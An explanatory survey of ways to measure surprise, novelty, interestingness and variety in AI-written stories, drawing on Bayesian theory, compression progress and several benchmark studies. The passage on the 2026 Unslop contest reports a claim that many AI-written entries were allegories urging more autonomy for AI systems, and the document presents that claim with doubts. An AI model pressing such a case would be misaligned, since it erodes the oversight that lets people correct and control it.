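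The ending also fails to explain the boots. Once the reader knows that the vicar did it, the boots have a probability of 1/8, compared with 1/4 before, so the ending makes them harder to explain by 1 bit. The boots had earlier cut the vicar's probability from 1/4 to 1/8, which is also 1 bit. The two figures always match, because Bayes's rule says that

P(clue | culprit) / P(clue) = P(culprit | clue) / P(culprit)

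For a reader with one consistent set of probabilities, an ending can explain the clues only to the extent that the clues had already made the ending more likely.

Authors get around this because people don't read like that. Suppose the boots had newspaper in the toes, and an earlier page mentioned the vicar's small feet. A careless reader skips over the newspaper and ends up with the beliefs in the table. A careful reader might give the vicar a probability of 3/4, and the proof would then have a surprisal of only 0.4 bits. The author wants the same person to read carelessly the first time and carefully when looking back.

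### Fair play and the hindsight gap

Writers of detective fiction call this fair play. A reader should have a genuine chance of solving the mystery but should not find it easy. Wagner and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem about different kinds of reader. They compare each one with a know-it-all who knows everything there is to know about how the stories get written, though not which of the possible endings will come. A reader's uninformedness is the cross-entropy

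U = −Σ p*(y) log₂ p(y)

where p*(y) is the know-it-all's probability for suspect y and p(y) is the reader's. With four suspects, a reader who has no idea scores 2 bits. A reader who scores more than that has been misled, which Wagner and colleagues call strong surprise. They also imagine a brilliant reader who makes the best possible use of the clues. Clue effectiveness is the amount by which the clues lower the brilliant reader's uninformedness. The intelligence gap is how much more the clues help the brilliant reader than the ordinary one. The theorem then states:

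strong surprise + clue effectiveness ≤ intelligence gap

Suppose the clues lower the brilliant reader's surprise at the solution from 2 bits to 0.5 and raise an ordinary reader's to 3. Clue effectiveness is then 1.5 bits, the ordinary reader is 1 bit worse off than someone with no idea, and the gap between the two readers is 2.5 bits. An author who wants to mislead readers more without weakening the clues has to widen this gap. If the clues are enough to solve the case, the solution cannot strongly surprise someone who reads as well as the brilliant reader.

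The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so it is more useful as a guide to what to measure than as a finding about fiction. It holds on average over all the stories a writer might produce, so a single story can still fool an excellent reader. The theory differs from that of Ely and colleagues, whose audience holds beliefs that are right on average. Such an audience can enjoy a twist, but an author cannot systematically mislead it.

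One person can experience both surprise and coherence because the ending changes how they read. The hindsight gap is how much more effective the clues become when a reader goes back over the story knowing who did it. Wagner and colleagues show that if the ending fully explains the clues, a larger surprise or more effective clues require a larger hindsight gap. Their example is Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, whose narrator turns out to be the murderer. The evidence against him is all in his own account, but most readers trust a narrator. The same constraint makes long mysteries harder to write, because each useful clue leaves less room for surprise unless the misdirection grows too.

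To test this, they had 13 models from the Gemini, Llama and GPT families write ten detective stories each, with 25 paragraphs per story. Logarithms of very small probabilities are unstable, so the practical scores instead use the share of paragraphs after which a reader's leading suspect is the real culprit. To simulate the gullible reader, they asked OpenAI's o3-mini to treat the events as real and ignore the writer's interests. To simulate the know-it-all, they stopped each story at several points, had the model that wrote it continue it 5 to 20 times, and counted how often each suspect turned out to be guilty. A story's surprise score is 1 minus the gullible reader's share, its coherence score is the know-it-all's share, and its fair-play score is the know-it-all's share minus the gullible reader's.

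Generated stories with more surprise did not tend to have more coherence, which suggests that writing ability is not a single quality. The correlation between the two was −0.10, which is not distinguishable from zero, and −0.38 across 36 stories when the coherence score came from people's guesses instead. Surprise scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but newer and larger models did not consistently do better at fair play. In six of the ten stories by Llama 3.3 70B and four of the ten by GPT-4o, the know-it-all had no real advantage over the gullible reader.

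The researchers also scored stories by Christie and by Arthur Conan Doyle.

| | Poirot stories (Christie) | Holmes stories (Conan Doyle) |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, with o3-mini as the gullible reader | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Coherence, from people's guesses | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Fair play, people compared with the gullible reader | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The combined score puts Christie ahead of Conan Doyle, which matches critics' long-held view that her misdirection is better. Coherence alone would have put Conan Doyle ahead. But only 11 of these stories had human guesses, and o3-mini's training data may have included such famous plots. The method also requires each suspect to be a separate person. In "The Man with the Twisted Lip", Hugh Boone is listed as the culprit and Neville St. Clair as an innocent suspect, but they are the same man. "A Case of Identity" and "The Disappearance of Mr. Davenheim" have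 the same problem.

Twenty people read stories one paragraph at a time, guessed the culprit after each paragraph, and rated the whole story at the end. They rated the published stories well above the generated ones for fairness, coherence and enjoyment, but not clearly higher for surprise. One likely reason is that a badly constructed story is surprising too. The computed surprise score correlated at only 0.15 with readers' ratings of surprise. For coherence, the correlations were 0.16 when the score came from people's guesses and 0.11 when it came from models. These correlations are too weak for choosing between two particular stories. Wagner and colleagues add that anyone who knew the formula for the generated stories, in which one innocent character must look guilty, could almost always name the culprit. Some of the know-it-all's advantage may therefore come from knowing the formula rather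 than from the clues.

### Learning as the measure

Fair play works for a story with a hidden answer and a short list of candidates. Learning progress needs neither. Its simplest form is the fall in a text's average surprisal once the reader or model has read it:

progress(x) = S_before(x) − S_after(x)

In 1990 Schmidhuber built a system that was rewarded whenever its predictions were wrong, on the assumption that large errors meant there was something to learn. Such a system can get stuck watching anything random, a failure that researchers call the noisy TV problem. To fix this, in 1991 he changed the reward to depend on how much the predictions improved.

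His later theory expresses this in terms of compression. A token with a surprisal of 3 bits takes about 3 bits to store, so a model that predicts data better can also store it in less space. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer when the observer can describe it briefly, and interesting while that description is still getting shorter:

I(D, t) ∝ ∂B(D, t) / ∂t

Here B is the beauty of data D to the observer at time t, and I is its interestingness. White noise can't be compressed, and the view in the dark is already compressed as far as it can be, so neither stays interesting. The theory also accounts for differences between readers. Schmidhuber notes that people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to like Schönberg more than people who haven't, which he attributes to their being able to find the pattern. Silvia's account of interest is similar, but it depends on feeling able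 to understand something rather than on finding a pattern in it. The evidence in Schmidhuber's paper is largely anecdotal, and includes his grinning at himself in a mirror while he learned to juggle. He proposed experiments to test whether people enjoy themselves most when their predictions are improving fastest.

For a language model, reading can mean a few rounds of training on the text. The table gives invented surprisals, in bits per token, for four texts of 1,000 tokens each.

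| Text | Before reading | After reading | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrase | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Routine report | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Story with a prepared twist | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Random letters | 12.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

Before reading, the random letters rank first by average surprisal, but the story ranks first if interest peaks at 3.6 bits. Progress correctly ranks the story above the report and the repeated phrase, but the random letters again rank first by a wide margin.

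### When memorising passes for progress

The random letters score highest because a large neural network can memorise them. After enough training, it predicts each letter from the ones before it. According to the theory, noise offers nothing to learn, but this version of the score counts memorising as learning.

Testing the model on other text is one answer. The developer trains it on one set of random letters and measures its surprisal on a new set, where what it memorised is useless. Another answer is to count the cost of the changed model. To store a text by means of a trained model, one has to store both the model and whatever the model fails to predict:

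total bits = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the text using the model

The second table applies both corrections to the same four texts, again with invented numbers. The first column of numbers gives progress on fresh text of the same kind, in bits per token. The other columns give totals for the whole text, in bits.

| Text | Progress on fresh text | Bits saved on the text | Bits added to the model | Net saving |
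|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrase | 0.0 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Routine report | 0.1 | 300 | 250 | 50 |
| Story with a prepared twist | 0.3 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Random letters | 0.0 | 11,000 | 11,100 | −100 |

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes how the combined description length of a network and its data changes during training. While the network is only memorising, each bit added to its description saves about one bit on the data, so the total stays level. The total falls when the network learns a regularity that explains many examples at once.

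Describing a network's weights in as few bits as possible is difficult, so they point to a practical approximation. The developer feeds in the data piece by piece, records the model's surprisal on each piece before training on it, and adds up the results. Memorising a piece can't change the score already recorded for it, so it helps only if something similar comes up later.

Both corrections have weaknesses. Testing on fresh text favours templates. After reading one standard legal disclaimer, a model will predict the next hundred very well, whereas reading a brilliant twist may not improve its predictions of other stories at all. Counting the size of the model favours any text with a simple hidden rule. Schmidhuber points out that the digits of π look random although a very short program can produce them. A page of those digits would score very highly with a model that found the rule, even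 though most people would rather read the report.

### Forecasting further progress

The developer also gets these scores only after training the model on a text, too late to decide whether the training is worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore propose defining interestingness as a forecast. They note that in everyday speech, people call something interesting when they feel there is more in it to discover. They ask whether past progress on a piece of data can predict future progress.

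Their theory treats all data as strings of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and they use a version that limits the program's running time. Raising the limit can allow a shorter program, and each drop in length represents a discovery. To judge a new object in context, they join it to a compressed record of the system's existing knowledge. The object may be noise, contain a pattern of its own, or share a pattern with the older material. They regard the shared pattern as the most interesting case.

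The main result concerns stagnation, meaning how far the search has gone since the last drop. If g is the length of the stagnation, measured in bits of added model complexity, the probability of another drop is roughly

P(another drop) ≈ 2⁻ᵍ

ignoring a smaller correction. Each extra bit without a discovery halves the chance of another one. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter, although many practical systems choose what to learn next by the size of their recent progress.

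The forecast also depends on where the strings come from. If random typing produced them directly, little further progress is likely. If random typing produced programs, and the programs produced the strings, the probability of another drop falls at the same rate but the expected progress is much greater. If slow programs are also less likely than fast ones, the theory predicts almost no further progress.

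These results hold for running times that no real computer could reach. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length on three very simple kinds of computer, stopping each program after at most 100,000 steps. They ran about 120 million programs on one, 34 million on another and 2.3 billion on the third. On all three, the average progress still to come shrank as the stagnation grew, as the theory predicts. The penalty for slow programs had a milder effect than in theory.

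Herrmann and Schmidhuber did not test any prose, and a detective novel is close to the worst case for their rule. The reader may go a hundred pages without a breakthrough because the author is saving it for the last chapter. In the theory, such strings are possible but rare, whereas novelists write them on purpose. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that familiar kinds of content should change the forecast, and suggest that in structured subjects the whole history of progress may matter. For choosing among drafts, their rule would at most be a sensible default when nothing else is known.

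### The argument over real documents

In an online discussion about benchmarks for creativity, one participant proposed learning progress as a test of generated writing, under names such as "reducible surprise". A model trained on most of the internet should find dull text predictable, so surprise is a promising sign. Random text is surprising too, but an interesting text should become less surprising once the model has trained on it or been given a summary of it. The same test would also identify dull writing by people.

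Another participant doubted that likelihood could measure interest. When he looked at passages with the improbable words highlighted, the highlighted parts had little in common with what he found interesting. He also said that compression scores for computer code had led some people to conclude that JavaScript was the best programming language. The first participant replied that neither example involved learning, because highlighting shows surprise before reading, and the ordinary file compressors used in such comparisons mostly detect repeated strings. The reply is fair, but it shows only that these examples don't count against the idea.

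The proposer had tried it and found the results disappointing. He trained a small add-on to a language model on each document and recorded the percentage fall in perplexity. By this measure, a corporate announcement about OpenAI's board was more novel than the Wikipedia article on LK-99, a material that some researchers had claimed to be a room-temperature superconductor. He had expected the opposite, because the article was full of new observations and the announcement was deliberately vague.

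One comparison between two documents proves little, and this one used the uncorrected score, the percentage fall in perplexity on the training text itself. The announcement may have scored higher because stock phrases are easy to learn, while a few rounds of training may not be enough to learn a page of measurements. Testing the model on a second article about LK-99 would have been fairer.

The sceptic objected on practical grounds that companies do not release the full probabilities of the most widely used models, and that post-training has distorted those probabilities anyway. He had no interest in a benchmark that could not run on those models. This is a serious problem for studying a commercial model's own predictions, but it matters less for scoring the model's text, because a developer can give the text to a separate base model with public weights and measure how much that model learns.

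The score then depends on the choice of base model. A model already trained on the LK-99 article has little left to learn from it, whereas a person who has never heard of the material might find every paragraph new.

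## Measuring novelty against other texts

A developer can also measure novelty without using prediction, by comparing a text directly with a stated collection of earlier ones. The result depends on the collection, much as learning progress depends on the base model. It also depends on which features the developer compares, because a text can retell an old plot in entirely new words.

### Matching word sequences

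An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The simplest measure looks up each of a text's n-grams in the collection and reports the share that are missing:

novelty = (n-grams missing from the collection) / (all n-grams in the text)

Take the sentence "Every autumn my grandmother robbed her own shop", and suppose the collection contains "Every autumn my grandmother" and "her own shop", but none of the sentence's three-word sequences that include "robbed". Three of its six three-word sequences are then new, so its novelty is 0.5. Its novelty rises to 0.8 with four-word sequences and 1 with five-word sequences. A developer can therefore change the score considerably by changing the sequence length, n.

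Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, avoid choosing a single length. For a minimum length L, they find the share of words that belong to no matching sequence of L words or more, which they call L-uniqueness. Their Creativity Index adds up this share over a range of lengths. For the sentence about the grandmother, with lengths from 3 to 5, the calculation is:

| Minimum length L | Words inside a match | L-uniqueness |
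|---|---|---|
| 3 | all except "robbed" | 1/8 |
| 4 | "Every autumn my grandmother" | 4/8 |
| 5 | none | 8/8 |

The index is 0.125 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.625. A stock sentence that appears whole in the collection scores 0.

Checking every sequence would be slow, since even eight words contain 36 of them. Lu and colleagues' algorithm, DJ Search, starts at the first word and extends the sequence until the collection no longer contains it, which happens at "robbed" in the example. It then drops "Every" and continues from the same end point, because if a long sequence occurs in the collection, so does every part of it. Both ends of the sequence only move forwards, so a text needs at most two lookups per word, or 16 here.

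Lu and colleagues used a collection of 900 million web documents to compare published novels, poems and speeches with text that five language models wrote from the opening sentences of such works. The index for human writing was higher than the models' average by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative did not significantly change its index. Post-training on human preferences lowered the models' index by an average of 30%.

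These comparisons depend on how the researchers treated the collection. A famous novel would score zero against a web that contains it, so they removed documents that copied or quoted each human text. Much of GPT-4's training data was newer than the collection, so anything it borrowed from that data would look original. The researchers therefore built another collection from text by three other models, and people scored 30% higher than GPT-4 against it. But scores against machine text mostly reflect how unlike a machine the writer is, which favours people. Classic literature scored 22% higher than popular fiction for young adults. Lu and colleagues suggest that its themes and rich language may be responsible, though old-fashioned English would also be rarer on the web.

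### Distance in meaning

Word matching misses paraphrase. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word or text. A trained model produces it, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the length of a. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If one story has the embedding (3, 4) and another has (4, 3), their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A third story at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 to the first. Distance is 1 minus similarity, so the second story is 0.04 away from the first and the third is 1 away.

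A text's novelty can then be measured as its distance from the nearest text in the collection. This would automate the rule that compared a new opening with the most similar of an editor's nine stories. Lu and colleagues use single-word embeddings so that DJ Search also counts close paraphrases as matches, and the human lead in novels then rose from 52% to 103%.

A single distance mixes subject, style and idea. Two stories about a lighthouse keeper may be close together even if one is about a murder and the other about a courtship, while the same murder story set in a bakery may look new.

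### Regenerating the plot

Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, wanted to compare the events in stories rather than the wording. They gave GPT-4 the beginning of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man hurrying to a station asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery. A test for copied wording would count these continuations as novel, but a reader who saw a dozen of them would not.

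Their method works on any story, whether a person or a model wrote it. They cut the story into segments of 30 or 50 words. After each segment, a language model writes 20 alternative continuations. For every segment i, GPT-4 then reads the continuations that started from each earlier point j and answers yes or no: does this contain a similar piece of plot, ignoring names and small details? The share of yes answers is the echo score pᵢⱼ. The segment's uniqueness, which they call its Sui Generis score, is a weighted average over the earlier points:

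SGᵢ = −Σⱼ λʲ ln pᵢⱼ / Σⱼ λʲ

Setting λ to 0.9 gives early points more weight, because an event the model can predict from the first paragraph is more of a cliché than one it can predict only just before it happens.

Suppose the third segment of the grandmother's story reveals that the constable has known about the robberies all along. This happens in 2 of the 20 continuations written after the first segment and in 10 of the 20 written after the second. The echo scores are 0.1 and 0.5, and the uniqueness score is

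(0.9 × 2.30 + 0.81 × 0.69) / (0.9 + 0.81) = 1.54

If the event turned up once in each set of 20, the score would be 3.0. If it never turned up, the logarithm would be infinite. The top score in Xu and colleagues' example is 13.82, the value for a chance of one in a million, so they evidently replaced zero with a tiny number. The gap between one echo and none is therefore far larger than any other step on the scale, and a story's average score mostly reflects how many of its events never recur in 20 attempts.

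A story's novelty score can change when it is compared with more alternative continuations. Xu and colleagues built one story by having GPT-4 write 100 options at each step and keeping the one with the highest score. The story did as well as human writing when compared with 20 continuations per point, but with 100 it scored 3.8, which was 6.4 points below a human story from the same prompt.

They applied the method to 50 stories from an online writing forum and 50 plot summaries of television episodes, along with versions by GPT-4 and Llama 3. The human stories scored significantly higher. Scoring Llama 3's stories against GPT-4's continuations instead of its own raised their scores by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, whereas the gap between the human stories and Llama 3's was more than 6 points. Llama 3's plots were therefore nearly as common among GPT-4's continuations as among its own, which means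 that models from two different companies produced much the same stories.

Four people then rated how surprising they found each of 159 segments from nine of Llama 3's stories. Their average rating had a correlation of 0.55 with the uniqueness score, higher than the correlation between any one rater and the other three. The score matched readers' ratings much more closely than Wagner and colleagues' measure of surprise in detective stories did, though ranking passages may be easier than ranking whole stories.

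Xu and colleagues also asked people whether pairs of plot segments matched, and compared their answers with several automatic measures. GPT-4's yes-or-no answers correlated with the human ones at 0.85, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity and 0.23 for an n-gram measure. There were only 20 pairs, and the human judges agreed with one another only fairly well, but the measures ranked in the order one would expect. Using a language model is expensive, though. Scoring a 500-word story took 910 calls, or about $7 at 2025 prices.

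### Variety within one model's output

Novelty relative to past texts is different from variety among a model's outputs. Outputs can be varied without being novel, as when a model recites a different Grimm fairy tale for each request. The reverse is also possible, if the model answers every request with the same unprecedented story. Word-sequence novelty and the Creativity Index compare a text with past texts. The Sui Generis score is closer to a measure of variety, because it compares a story with what a model would otherwise have written. It would give the highest score to a very old joke that never appeared in the model's other outputs.

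Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, measured variety directly. They collected prompts that should have many different answers, some written for the benchmark and others taken from real users' requests, and tested 20 leading models. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), 100 of the prompts were hand-picked, and one is a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. The researchers annotated 1,100 pairs of answers to establish when two count as equivalent. To score a model, they sorted k of its answers into groups of equivalent ones and counted the groups. If ten rolls of the die give 14 seven times, 7 twice and 18 once, the score is 3 out of 10.

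The benchmark also accounts for quality by modelling a user who asks for another answer with probability p after each one. If p is 0.8, this user sees a second answer 80% of the time and a third 64% of the time, so a good idea that arrives ninth counts for little. The models produced significantly less variety than human writers, and larger models often produced less than smaller ones from the same family. Models produced more variety when they were asked for a new answer with their earlier ones still in context.

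Different models may also give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied this with Infinity-Chat, a set of open-ended requests from real users. In one example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and converted the 1,250 answers into embeddings. They reported that the answers formed only two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

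In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) disputed that description. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, again 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. They found one dominant comparison and a long tail of rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers and the weaver in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, the river appeared in 90.2% and the weaver in 3.3%.

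This correction makes the answers look more alike, if anything, because some of the less common metaphors came from models that offered several. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river, and the variety was equivalent to only 1.86 equally common metaphors. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it shows more sameness than most of the others.

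Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of the embedding scores is more damaging. Jiang and colleagues treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and their baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which typically scored about 0.11. Two answers to the same prompt are bound to be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs answering the same prompt with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the raw similarity came from answering the same question.

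Neither team collected human answers. Many people would also say that time is a river, so without a few hundred human metaphors to compare, nobody can tell how much of this sameness is specific to the models.

### A pattern that single stories hide

All these counts require someone to decide in advance what a repeat looks like. The 2026 Unslop contest for AI-written fiction may have produced a kind of sameness that nobody had thought to count. The entries included urban horror, martial-arts comedy and fairy tales, but the essayist Gwern claimed in the judges' report that a large fraction of them worked as allegories of being a chatbot, often with the moral that AI systems should have more autonomy. Most judges had not noticed this while reading the semifinalists. Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* quotes the report as saying that none of the judges had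 expected it.

One of Gwern's examples is "The Tallyman", about a creature that collects debts. The creature talks like a clerk, must follow its own rules, and seems to regret that it can't take less than it is owed. In the Hacker News thread on the report, *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, one reader could not find the allegory and suggested that the obsession was the judge's. He said Senator McCarthy would have found communism in half the stories. Gwern defended the reading in detail but admitted that an easier example might have been better.

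The sceptic has a point, because folklore is full of servants and demons who must obey rules. The contest's organiser may also have influenced the theme. According to *Machining Friction*, an essay by one of the semifinalists, the company had already published five thousand AI-generated novels in which the AI is friendly, so entrants may have been thinking about AI. A fair test would mix the entries with human-written stories on similar premises, hide which were which, and ask readers to mark any such allegory.

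If the pattern is real, word matching would miss it, and embeddings probably would too, since the stories differ so much on the surface. The yes-or-no check in *Echoes in AI* could test for a theme instead of an event, but somebody would first have to think of the theme.

### Whether new phrases are creative ones

A measure of novelty is useful for finding interesting text only if readers value what it detects. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested word-sequence novelty against the judgments of 26 professional writers. The main material was 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and 50 that two open models, OLMo and OLMo 2, wrote from summaries of the same passages. A writer judged whether each highlighted expression made sense on its own, made sense in context and was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. The study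 gathered 8,618 such annotations, including those from a small follow-up on GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

To score novelty, the researchers searched the trillions of tokens in the open models' training data. For each word, they found the longest run of words immediately before it that also occurs in that data, and calculated how often the word follows that run. If the longest match before "shop" is "her own", which occurs 1,000 times and is followed by "shop" 20 times, then "shop" gets a probability of 0.02. An expression's novelty is its perplexity under these probabilities.

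More novel expressions were more likely to be rated creative, and each increase of one standard deviation in novelty roughly doubled the odds. About 91% of judgements on expressions in the top quarter for novelty still did not rate them creative, but the writers marked only about 7% of all the highlighted expressions as novel, so almost any filter would let through mostly ordinary phrases. A more serious problem is that a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty, and a filter would have discarded them. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses very common words, and which a writer praised for showing the narrator's emotional distance from his partner.

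In the human passages, new expressions fitted their context as well as familiar ones, but in those by OLMo and OLMo 2, the newer an expression was, the less likely it was to fit. In one of GPT-5's failures, someone says blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". Training a model to maximise this score could easily produce more expressions that don't fit.

Saakyan and colleagues then tested whether such scores predict which of two passages experts prefer, using imitations of famous authors by trained writers and by language models. Experts were more likely to prefer passages with a higher Creativity Index. A count of the novel expressions that GPT-5 found in each passage predicted their choices slightly better, and once the analysis included that count, the index did not significantly improve the prediction. However, every pair contained one human passage and one model passage,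 and Lu and colleagues had already shown that the Creativity Index detects machine text well. If the experts mostly preferred the human versions, a detector could predict their choices without measuring anything they valued.

### Combining novelty with quality

The obvious response is to require quality as well. Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, measure originality o as the share of a text's n-grams that do not appear in the model's training data. A judge model rates quality, which they rescale to a number q between 0 and 1. They combine the two with the harmonic mean:

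score = 2oq / (o + q)

Like multiplying the two numbers, this stops high originality from making up for very low quality. The table applies it to three texts with invented ratings.

| Text | Originality | Quality | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh story | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Cliché | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Gibberish | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The ordinary average puts gibberish above the cliché. The harmonic mean puts it last and leaves the fresh story well ahead of both.

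The formula treats its two inputs as interchangeable, so a clumsy story with an originality of 0.80 and a quality of 0.60 would tie with the fresh one. If n is large enough, nearly every text has an originality close to 1, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the judge model.

The combined score also doesn't correct for originality that word matching misses. Kafka's ending uses a common phrase, "Give it up". If its originality score were 0.10, its combined score could be at most 0.18, even with a perfect score for quality. An ending that gave directions to the station by way of a bakery could score higher if its wording were slightly unusual.

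## Collecting readers' judgements

Readers have to judge whether Kafka's ending is more interesting than directions by way of a bakery. A developer can use their answers to check formulas like these, or to train a reward model, which learns from judgements of some texts to score others. The answers depend on which readers the developer asks and how.

### What to ask

A developer could ask readers which of two texts is more interesting, which is better, or which they would go on reading. The choice of question can change the result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had people compare pairs of short imitations of famous authors, one by a trained writer and one by a language model working from a prompt. General readers had no clear preference when asked which passage better captured the author's style, but they favoured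 the models' passages when asked which was better written.

Asking which passage is "better" also leaves readers to supply their own standard. Readers in this experiment had to explain each choice in a few sentences. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed such explanations, apparently from the same experiment. General readers mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, and often praised a passage for being easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. A reward model trained on both sets of answers would learn a mixture of the two standards.

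Developers can ask readers which text is "more interesting", since that is the quality they want, but the answers will also depend on readers' interest in the topic. An angler, for example, will still choose the article about trout. Comparing only texts written from the same prompt reduces this problem.

Readers who answer "Would you read on?" are predicting their own behaviour. The developer can check this prediction by showing them two openings and letting them continue with only one. Their choice shows which opening they prefer, but it measures only the interest that keeps people reading, so the developer also needs to ask those who finish how interesting they found the text.

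Websites already record readers' behaviour, such as votes and how far people read. These records cost little to collect and come from people reading for their own reasons. Researchers have used votes on Reddit stories to build a dataset of preference pairs. But votes depend on how many people saw a story. A story with 200 votes from 10,000 readers pleased 2% of them, and one with 20 votes from 400 readers pleased 5%, yet ranking by votes puts the first far ahead. How far someone reads is also an imperfect measure, because they may stop for reasons unrelated to the story, such as their train arriving.

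### Ratings or pairs

Ratings are easy to collect but hard to compare, because people use scales differently. Suppose a strict reader would give story A 4 out of 10 and story B 3, while a generous reader would give them 8 and 7. If the strict reader rates only A and the generous reader rates only B, B gets the higher score even though both readers would prefer A.

Asking each reader to choose between A and B removes this difficulty, and Chakrabarty and colleagues did so, placing the two passages on the left and right at random. But a preference pair doesn't show whether the winner was any good. One of two dreadful stories still wins, and a reader who sees no difference has to guess. The number of pairs also grows quickly, since 100 stories need only 100 ratings from each reader but make 4,950 possible pairs. A reasonable compromise is to show two stories together and have the reader rate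 both. The developer can then derive a preference when the ratings differ, and can still see when both stories were rated poorly.

### Which readers

In 2023 Chakrabarty and colleagues had language models write stories from the plots of published fiction, and asked experts to judge them alongside the originals. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas report in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* that the models fell well short of experienced writers. Because that study compared 2023 models with professionals, they compared models with ordinary people instead.

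In one study, 60 people and 60 language models were asked to write stories of up to five sentences that used three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", in an unconventional way. Two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience served as experts. They and three language models rated all 431 usable stories for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness. Another 96 people, who were not experts, rated 273 of the stories, and each of these stories received five ratings.

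The people's stories scored higher than the models' on automatic measures of novelty, surprise and diversity, and the experts' ratings broadly followed those measures. But the non-experts and the models rated the models' stories as more creative. Ismayilzada and colleagues report that linguistic complexity, including the number of words, drove the ratings by non-experts and models, while the experts responded more to complexity of meaning. A developer who collects judgements from the public should therefore compare texts of similar length.

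Expertise may not be the whole explanation, because each expert read 431 stories, whereas a non-expert read about 14. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in the models' stories, while no five-word phrase occurred more than twice in the stories people wrote. Someone who reads all the stories will probably tire of a repeated phrase that a reader of 14 may never notice.

The models agreed with one another more closely than the experts or the non-experts did. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the stories rather than the raters, was at least 0.86 on every question except whether a person or a machine wrote the story. The correlation ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 for the experts and from 0.43 to 0.71 for the non-experts. Judges can agree closely because they share a bias, such as one towards longer stories.

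Chakrabarty and colleagues found a similar split between experts and the public, but the split depended on how the machine text was produced. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, who wrote the human passages and judged one another's. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees. In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, including 20 sample passages by the author being imitated. In the other, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

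They report the results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the human one. This ratio is the square of the model's odds. A model that wins 58% of comparisons has odds of 58 to 42, or 1.38, and therefore an odds ratio of about 1.9. The table gives the odds ratios, with the approximate share of comparisons the models won in brackets.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | GPT-4o trained on the author |
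|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, experts preferred human writing to that of prompted models 82.7% of the time, but preferred the writing of specially trained models 62% of the time.

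When the experts did not know a passage's source, they apparently objected to a set of recognisable habits rather than to machine writing itself. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of those from the specially trained models. The more confidently it identified a prompted passage, the less often the experts chose that passage, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this relationship.

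These passages were at most 450 words long, and readers weren't asked which was more interesting. The comparison was also uneven, because the human writers worked from 20 excerpts while the specially trained models had learned from the author's complete works. The experts had similar training to the human writers, which may have helped the human passages in both conditions.

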